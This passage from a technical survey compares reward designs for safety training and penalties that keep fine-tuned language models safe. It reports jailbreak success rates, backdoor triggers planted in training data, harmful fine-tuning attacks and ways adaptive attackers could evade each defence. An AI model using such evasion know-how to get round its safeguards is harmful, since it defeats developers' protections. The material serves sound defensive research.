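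Han's results offer limited evidence on whether a fixed weight can replace an adjustable one. With Jev, a fixed linear weight of 2 on harm gave 8.1% harm, close to the 7.6% from an adjustable multiplier. With the Qwen scorer, the same weight gave 9.7%, compared with 7.1% for the two-channel method, so a weight that works with one scorer may be wrong for another. But these were single runs, and the effect of a limit varied widely between runs. With Jev, the limits lowered harm by 5.7 points in one run and by only 0.2 in another.

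Most of the 1,037 test prompts, which came from four public collections, were jailbreak prompts. They included requests written inside images and well-known jailbreak templates, along with some openly malicious requests. The two-channel method reduced harm from 10.1% to 5.1% when the harmful intent was in the image, and from 28.9% to 12.8% on HADES, a collection of image-based jailbreaks not used in training.

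In the main tests, the model gave one response to each prompt, at a temperature of zero. Han also sampled three responses to each prompt and counted an attack as successful if any of them was harmful. Correcting the scores lowered this success rate from 19.2% to 10.3%. All these attacks came from fixed lists, and Han didn't adapt any of them to the finished model.

The same judge supplied labels for the correction and evaluated the test responses, which could have favoured the method. When Han used another model's labels for the correction, harm was 6.6% instead of 6.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. One person labelled 200 responses and mostly agreed with the judge, although the judge missed about 28% of the harmful ones. The method may matter less for larger models. An 8-billion-parameter version already met the limit on harm, so the corrected multiplier stayed at zero.

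### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a reward that needs no multiplier, which OpenAI used to train GPT-5. Earlier models, such as o3, learned to comply or refuse according to whether the user's intent seemed harmful, which made them sensitive to wording. In one example, o3 refused a direct question about setting off pyrotechnics but fully answered a more technical request for the same information.

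Safe-completion training judges the response instead. The reward for response i is

r_i = h_i · s_i,

where h_i is helpfulness and s_i is safety, both between 0 and 1. A response that fully complies with OpenAI's content policy has a safety score of 1, a severe or definite violation has a score of 0, and a minor or borderline violation falls in between. Helpfulness can be direct, which means doing what the user asked, or indirect, which means offering a safe alternative or a well-explained refusal. Either kind can earn a high score.

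For example, the policy treats a question about car thieves' most effective methods as borderline. It allows a broad overview of well-known methods but not instructions. The scores below are invented, and the last column subtracts a penalty of 0.25 · (1 − s) for comparison.

| Response | h | s | h · s | h − 0.25 · (1 − s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Overview with advice on protecting a car | 0.7 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
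| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Under the small penalty, the detailed instructions score highest because their extra helpfulness outweighs the harm. With multiplication, they score zero however helpful they are. The overview also scores much higher than the bare refusal, so training rewards the model for offering safe help.

The product h · s equals h − h · (1 − s), so it is a kind of penalty weighted by the response's helpfulness. The same violation therefore reduces the reward more for a helpful response than for a useless one. This makes sense if harmful answers are dangerous because of the detailed help they give.

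But multiplication doesn't enforce a strict limit. Suppose a fourth response answers the question almost completely with only a minor violation, so that h is 0.95 and s is 0.8. Its reward is 0.76, which beats the safe overview's 0.70. A penalty with a weight of 2 would reduce its score to 0.55 and leave the overview in first place. With the product, the developer has no weight to raise and would have to make the safety scores stricter. There is also no threshold comparable to d to show how much harm the training is meant to allow.

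Multiplication also gives zero to both a severe violation and a completely useless refusal. The indirect helpfulness score prevents this by giving the model credit for a good refusal.

Before this stage, supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to consult the policy in its reasoning and choose between a full answer, a limited answer and a refusal with alternatives. Intent matters less than before, but the policy still calls for a refusal if a user clearly states a harmful purpose, even when the information would otherwise be allowed.

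### Safe-completions compared with refusals

In a controlled experiment, Yuan and colleagues trained and compared two models that were meant to differ only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, but those models differ in many other ways, so only the first comparison isolates the effect of safe-completions.

The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four responses to each. A language model classified each prompt as benign, malicious or dual-use, meaning that the request could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Automated graders then judged whether each response was safe and rated the helpfulness of the safe ones from 1 to 4.

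In the controlled experiment, safe-completion training made responses to ambiguous requests safer. Safety changed little on benign and malicious prompts, apart from a small decline on malicious requests for help with illegal activity. Helpfulness rose slightly on benign and ambiguous prompts and by more than a point on malicious ones. Much of the gain on malicious prompts probably comes from better refusals. The reward had trained the model to offer safety advice and useful alternatives, which graders scored at 2 and 3 points, compared with 1 for a bare refusal.

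GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 on all three kinds of prompt, with gains of 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests and 10 on malicious ones.

The violations that remained were also milder on average. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the controlled experiment, safe-completions didn't change how often responses to these prompts were safe, but the unsafe responses were again less severe.

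People who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy reached similar conclusions. Yuan and colleagues asked them to compare pairs of responses to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity.

| | Controlled: refusal | Controlled: safe-completion | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Judged more helpful | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

In the controlled pair, reviewers also gave the lowest safety rating to the safe-completion model a third less often than to the other model. They gave it to GPT-5 half as often as to o3.

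These results mainly concern ordinary prompts and ambiguous requests. Some of the users' prompts may have been jailbreaks, but Yuan and colleagues don't report them separately or give an attack success rate. As with LARA, judging the response instead of the request could in principle help against jailbreaks. The o3 example supports this, but it only compares two wordings of one request and doesn't test the method against attackers.

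### Jailbreak tests of later OpenAI models

OpenAI's later system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models, include results for difficult conversations from ordinary use. OpenAI found GPT-5.5 about as safe as GPT-5.4 Thinking on these. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it built the test around cases its existing models handled badly, so the conversations are harder than typical requests. They don't test resistance to jailbreaks.

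OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes jailbreak tests, which OpenAI ran on the model without the classifiers and other safeguards it has in public use. One test used a fixed set of prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity, half of which came from an attacking model that OpenAI hadn't used to generate training data. Astra resisted more of the prompts than GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol, but the attackers had designed them to defeat earlier GPT models, so OpenAI expected those models to do badly.

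In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI gives figures for cybersecurity jailbreaks. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

The other test in the system card used attackers that could read the model's answers and change their approach over several turns. OpenAI hadn't trained Astra against these attackers and describes them as quite different from the ones it had used. At each of several attack budgets, the model passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of the allowed attempts. Astra did better than earlier models. This test is much harder than the tests of Safe RLHF and its successors described earlier, because the attacks were both adaptive and unfamiliar.

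OpenAI attributes Astra's improvement to new training techniques aimed specifically at robustness. The tests compare whole models, not versions of Astra with and without the safe-completion reward, so they can't show how much that reward contributed.

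## Penalties that preserve safety in later fine-tuning

The penalties described so far help make a model safe. Developers can also use penalties to keep it safe during later fine-tuning. OpenAI and other companies fine-tune their models on examples that customers upload, for tasks such as summarising conversations or writing database queries. By 2024, researchers had found that a few harmful examples in such data could undo a model's safety training, and that even harmless data could weaken it.

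The provider already has a model that behaves well, so it can use that model as the reference, π_ref, and penalise departures from it during fine-tuning, without a reward model or a cost model. A heavy penalty on every change would also stop the model from learning the customer's task, so the methods differ mainly in what they keep from changing.

Researchers usually judge these methods by the harm rate, the share of plainly worded harmful requests that get a harmful response from the fine-tuned model. Many papers call this the attack success rate, because they treat the training data as the attack.

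### Holding the first tokens in place

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that safety training mostly changes how a response begins. On HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The version without safety training gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% when the researchers began its responses with "I apologize, but I cannot".

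Fine-tuning can quickly remove such a thin layer of protection. When Qi and colleagues trained the chat model on 100 harmful examples, its harm rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six updates, and the probabilities of the first few tokens changed most.

They suggest a similar explanation for the damage from harmless data. The chat model has learned to open ordinary answers with phrases like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but a customer's examples often start directly with the answer. Training therefore makes large changes to the first tokens, which may disrupt refusals. Ten updates on dialogue summaries raised the harm rate to 22.1%, and hundreds more updates raised it only slightly further.

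Their token-weighted constraint replaces the usual fine-tuning loss with

−Σ (2/β_t) · log σ(β_t · log ρ_t), where ρ_t = π(y_t) / π_ref(y_t).

The sum runs over the tokens of the example response, and ρ_t shows how much more likely token t has become than it was under the original model. The number β_t sets how firmly training holds position t. Each token gets the same update as in plain fine-tuning, multiplied by

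2 / (1 + ρ_t^β_t).

At the start, ρ_t is 1, so the multiplier is also 1. Once a token has become ten times as likely, the multiplier is 0.89 if β_t is 0.1, 0.48 if β_t is 0.5, and 0.02 if β_t is 2. Qi and colleagues set β_t to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four, and 0.1 for the rest.

For a very large β_t, the loss approaches 2 · max(log π_ref − log π, 0), a rectified penalty that provides no incentive to make a token more likely than it was under the original model. For smaller β_t, the update shrinks but never reverses, so the constraint slows the change but sets no limit on it.

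The table gives results for Llama-2-7B-Chat, averaged over three runs. The model's harm rate before fine-tuning was 1.5%. The task score is accuracy for mathematics and overlap with a reference text for the other two tasks.

| Training data | Harmful share | Harm, plain fine-tuning | Harm, token constraint | Task score, plain | Task score, token constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 100% | 88.9% | 4.6% | | |
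| Dialogue summaries | 0% | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7% | 50.1% |
| Database queries | 0% | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1% | 98.5% |
| School mathematics | 0% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7% | 37.4% |

The constraint limits gains mainly in mathematics, where the original model scored 25.5% and the constrained model improved about three quarters as much as the one with plain fine-tuning. On Gemma-1.1-7B, the constraint cut the harm rate after training on harmful examples from 81.6% to 1.9%. Harmless data hardly affected Gemma even without the constraint, so the danger from such data varies a lot between models.

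Qi and colleagues also tested the same β at every position on Llama-2. With a β of 0.1, the harm rate after training on harmful examples was 86.2%. With a β of 2, it was 0.5%, but the model solved only 2.1% of the mathematics problems. Varying β by position was therefore important for protecting against harmful data without losing mathematics performance.

The choice of β mattered much less for harmless data. With β at 0.1 throughout, the harm rate was 3.9% after training on summaries and 3.3% after training on database queries, close to the rates in the table. A β of 0.1 barely changes the updates, so some of this protection may come from gradually raising the learning rate over the first ten updates of the constrained runs. Qi and colleagues found that this warm-up helped, although they credit the new loss with most of the improvement.

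### A stronger pull for risky data

The token constraint treats a harmful example and a recipe alike. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, strengthen the pull towards the original model when the training data look dangerous. Their adaptive regularization minimises

(1 − β) · L_task + β · KL, with β = 0.1 + 0.8s.

L_task is the ordinary supervised loss, and s is a risk score from 0 to 1. β is 0.1 for a batch that looks harmless and 0.9 for one that looks as harmful as possible.

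The risk score can come from either of two critics. One is a simple classifier that reads the original model's internal activations just before that model would begin to answer. The other is a language model, gpt-oss-20b, which rates the harmfulness of responses from 1 to 5. A rating of 4 becomes a risk score of 0.75, which sets β to 0.7.

Goel and colleagues tested five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Phi families. These are their average harm rates on HEx-PHI. The middle row is also averaged over five mixtures of harmful examples with general instructions.

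| Training data | Plain fine-tuning | Token constraint | Adaptive regularization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% harmful | 96.9% | 8.8% | 5.4% |
| 1% to 9% harmful | 83.2% | 7.4% | 3.9% |
| Harmless school mathematics | 16.1% | 12.0% | 9.5% |

Before any fine-tuning, the average harm rate was 3.9%.

When all the data are harmful, a fixed β of 0.9 works about as well as an adaptive β. The fixed β gave harm rates of 9.3% for Qwen2.5-3B and 6.7% for Llama-3.2-3B, compared with 9.1% and 6.7% for the adaptive β. This is expected because a good critic would keep β near 0.9 on such data. Adapting β can help only when some of the data are harmless and the model needs room to learn from them.

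But a critic that detects harmful content should give mathematics problems a low score, which keeps β near its minimum even though training on these problems can still make the model refuse fewer harmful requests. Phi-3.5-mini had a harm rate of 19.0% after training on mathematics, versus at most 4.0% after training on the mixtures that contained harmful examples. This result is consistent with the formula for β, though the two kinds of data also differ in other ways.

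The comparison with the token constraint on mixed data needs checking. For three of the models, the paper lists 15 pairs of harm rates, and in 14 of them the token constraint's rate is exactly 4.00 percentage points higher. Separate training runs would hardly ever produce such a regular gap.

Another problem with the tests on purely harmful data is that Goel and colleagues took both the 300 training examples and the test requests from HEx-PHI, so the model had probably seen many of the test requests during training. On HarmBench, their method reduced the average harm rate from 85.3% with plain fine-tuning to 9.5%, compared with 10.9% for the token constraint. The protection therefore extends beyond familiar requests, but its advantage over the older token constraint is small. It is also unclear which model judged the HEx-PHI responses, because the paper names GPT-4 in one place and gpt-oss-20b,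 which also serves as a critic, in another.

On the mixed data, the models' win rate for following general instructions averaged 69% with adaptive regularization, 68% with the token constraint and 71% with plain fine-tuning. In mathematics, accuracy averaged 72.2% with adaptive regularization and 68.6% with plain fine-tuning, down from 78.5% for the original models. Four of the five models got worse at mathematics when trained on it, so a penalty that keeps a model near its starting point will score well on such a test whether or not it lets the model learn.

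With the activation classifier, training takes as long as plain fine-tuning but needs about twice the peak memory, because it also uses the original model. Storing the original model's outputs in advance reduces peak memory to 1.25 times that of plain fine-tuning. The language model critic makes training about 18% slower. By the same measurements, the token constraint adds no time but doubles the memory.

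### Anchoring an internal state

A language model chooses each token using its final hidden state, a list of numbers that the last layer computes from the text so far. Each token has its own fixed list of numbers, w, and its score is h · w, where h is the hidden state. If the first token of a refusal scores 5 and the first token of a compliant answer scores 2, the model is e³, or about 20, times as likely to start with the refusal token. This ratio stays the same if the hidden state does.

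Safety Bottleneck Regularization (SBR), which Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Safety Anchor*, uses a few harmful prompts as anchors. Before training, the provider records the original model's hidden state at the end of each one. Training then minimises

L_task + κ · average of ‖h(x′) − h_ref(x′)‖²,

where x′ is an anchor prompt and the double bars measure the distance between the two states. Lu and colleagues write the weight as λ, but it stays fixed, at 50 in the main experiments.

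Llama-3.1-8B was trained for 20 passes over 1,000 examples. The share of harmful examples, taken from BeaverTails, varied between runs. The harmless examples asked the model to classify film reviews as positive or negative. A moderation model judged the trained models' responses to 1,000 other BeaverTails prompts.

| Harmful share | Harm, plain fine-tuning | Harm, token constraint | Harm, SBR | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, SBR |
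|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 67.9% | 21.5% | 4.1% | 93.8% | 93.9% |
| 10% | 67.8% | 25.9% | 5.8% | 94.6% | 94.2% |
| 20% | 71.9% | 29.9% | 8.2% | 93.8% | 93.9% |
| 30% | 74.3% | 33.3% | 7.3% | 94.4% | 93.7% |

The comparison doesn't include a harm rate for the model before fine-tuning, so some of the remaining 4% to 8% may predate fine-tuning. In mathematics, with 10% harmful data, SBR cut the harm rate from 71.1% to 5.6% and lowered accuracy only from 82.8% to 82.6%. The main experiments used eight anchors, which added 7% overhead to training.

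A single randomly chosen anchor reduced the harm rate from 67.8% to about 6%. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the positions of the hidden states. Those of unseen harmful prompts were an average distance of 2.5 from the anchor, compared with 6.8 for harmless ones, so holding one point in place may also hold nearby points. Anchoring an earlier layer left harm rates above 50%, apparently because the later layers could undo the effect.

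SBR's formula anchors only the final state at the end of a prompt, which determines only the first token of the response. It doesn't anchor the final states that determine later tokens, a further limit that the experiments don't test. SBR therefore seems to rely on the pattern that Qi and colleagues found, in which a response that starts as a refusal usually continues as one.

The token constraint did much worse in this table than in the original test on purely harmful data, even though harmful examples made up at most 30% of the training data here. The models, judges and training settings differ. Goel and colleagues found that the constraint's harm rate rises sharply at high learning rates. Each later group also tested the constraint against its own method, and none of these results shows how well the constraint would do if tuned as carefully.

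### Restricting the update

Training can accept a penalty if a change improves the fit to the customer's data enough. Two other methods restrict the changes themselves.

The gradient of a loss is the direction in which small changes to the weights raise it fastest. In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that the gradients of the safety loss lie mostly in a few directions, while those of the customer's task spread over many more, and that the two often conflict. Their method, safety-preserving fine-tuning (SPF), uses gradient projection to remove the conflicting part of each task update.

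Suppose a model has two weights and only the second affects safety, with lower values making refusals less likely. If fine-tuning on a task would change the weights by (3, −2), SPF would change them by (3, 0) instead. It would leave an update of (3, 2) as it is, because that update doesn't reduce safety. Zhang and colleagues report that SPF preserved task performance and recovered nearly all of the original safety on Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. They say one safe example is enough to estimate the main direction to protect.

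Lu and colleagues dispute the idea behind such methods. When they trained on harmful data but let the weights change only along randomly chosen directions, harmful behaviour returned in every trial. They conclude that harmful directions are everywhere, so blocking a few can't work. In a separate test that kept the total change to the weights small, the harm score still rose from 8 to 73 between steps 60 and 600, while the distance from the original weights fell from 0.90 to 0.88.

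The second experiment is strong evidence against simply penalising distance in the weights. The random-direction results are weaker evidence against gradient projection. A small update changes the safety loss by roughly the update multiplied by the safety gradient, so an update with no component along that gradient should leave the loss almost unchanged. A random direction will normally have some such component, which SPF would remove. It is unclear whether a direction estimated from a few examples covers all the refusals that matter as the weights change. Lu and colleagues didn't include SPF in their main comparison.

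*Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (Kim, Won and colleagues, 2026) requires that the safety loss rise by at most a small amount ε, but freezes part of the model rather than adding a penalty. Safety usually depends on combinations of weights, so freezing only the individual weights most important to safety may not be enough.

Suppose refusals depend on the sum of two weights, w₁ + w₂. Freezing w₁ doesn't protect the sum, because training can still change w₂. But the provider can describe the same two weights by their sum and difference, freeze the sum and train only the difference. Kim and colleagues' method, WSR-Tune, does this on a large scale. It finds new coordinates from the model's activations on harmful prompts paired with refusals, measures how strongly each coordinate affects the safety loss and freezes the ones that affect it most.

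On a safety-tuned Llama-2-7B, the average harm score after plain fine-tuning was 53.84. Freezing 10% of the original weights lowered it to 33.95, and freezing 50% lowered it to 18.43. WSR-Tune lowered it to 14.67 with 10% frozen. Its new coordinates evidently help, although these scores average over several kinds of prompt.

### Three different tests

Most of the harm rates above come from plainly worded harmful requests to the fine-tuned model. These tests measure whether the model still refuses as it did before fine-tuning, not whether it resists jailbreak prompts, even where the paper calls the result an attack success rate.

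Testing jailbreak prompts after fine-tuning is a separate experiment that also needs a baseline from the original model. If a jailbreak worked on half of the requests before fine-tuning and still works on half afterwards, the penalty has preserved the model's robustness to that jailbreak but not improved it. Lu and colleagues state that SBR doesn't directly address jailbreaks that leave the weights unchanged.

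Kim and colleagues average their scores over direct requests and three families of jailbreak prompt. If the four count equally, an average of 14.67 could mean a harmful response rate of about 20% on jailbreaks and zero on direct requests, or nearly 59% on direct requests and zero on jailbreaks. A provider worried about customers' ordinary data would want to see the separate rates.

Qi and colleagues' jailbreak results come from a model trained on 256 additional examples in which a response starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal, without the token constraint. This training lowered the success rate of a gradient-based search on HEx-PHI from 36.5% to 18.4%, and that of an attack that supplies the first five tokens of a harmful response from 42.1% to 2.8%. Later papers make the two methods easier to confuse by using the name DeepAlign for both. Lu and colleagues use it for the constraint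 on output tokens, but the formula that Zhang and colleagues give under that name describes the additional examples.

Backdoor tests fall between direct requests and jailbreaks. The attacker plants a trigger phrase in the training data so that the model refuses harmful requests unless the phrase appears. With the trigger present, Qi and colleagues' constraint reduced the harm rate from 90.9% to 10.9% on Llama-2. In Lu and colleagues' test, SBR reduced it from 65.7% to 4.7%. These results show protection against triggers planted in the training data, but jailbreak prompts can work without a planted trigger.

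The third test is an attack by someone who knows the defence. A customer who knew about adaptive regularization, for example, would look for data that the critic rates as harmless, and one who knew about SBR would look for harmful behaviour that the anchors don't affect. The main experiments on the three penalties used harmful examples, backdoors and, in two of the papers, examples that teach the model to obey every request. The researchers didn't design these data to exploit the penalty being tested. Lu and colleagues' experiments with restricted directions and distances come closer to such an attack, but they challenge the assumptions of other defences, not those of SBR.

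Longer training is a simpler way to stress-test a defence. Zhang and colleagues tested several existing defences by training Llama-3.1-8B on 100 harmful examples. With the strongest defence, the harm rate was 4.6% after five passes over the data, 10.8% after ten and 26.4% after twenty. A provider that tests only a short run could therefore seriously overestimate the protection.

### Who runs the training

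All five methods work only if whoever runs the training chooses to use them. A provider can make that choice for its customers. In Zhang and colleagues' threat model, a customer may upload any data but can't change the model's architecture, the loss or how training updates the weights. The customer therefore can't turn off the penalty and can only try to get around it through the data.

Someone who has the weights can fine-tune the model without the penalty, unfreeze the frozen coordinates or skip the projection. The results for plain fine-tuning then apply, such as the rise from 1.5% to 87.9% in six updates. A penalty from an earlier round of training doesn't prevent this, because it was part of the training procedure and isn't part of the model.

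Other defences try to make the weights harder to misuse. Vaccine, for instance, disturbs a model's internal representations during safety training so that the model learns to stay safe despite such changes. It gave little protection in two studies, though both groups were comparing it with their own methods. In Goel and colleagues' tests on purely harmful data, harm rates were 86% to 89% with Vaccine and 96% to 97% with plain fine-tuning. Lu and colleagues used data that were 10% harmful and found average harm rates of 62.5% with Vaccine and 70.7% without it.

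A provider that keeps the fine-tuned model on its own servers can also test it before the customer uses it and refuse to run it if the harm rate has risen. Once a customer has downloaded the weights, the provider can no longer prevent them from running the model.
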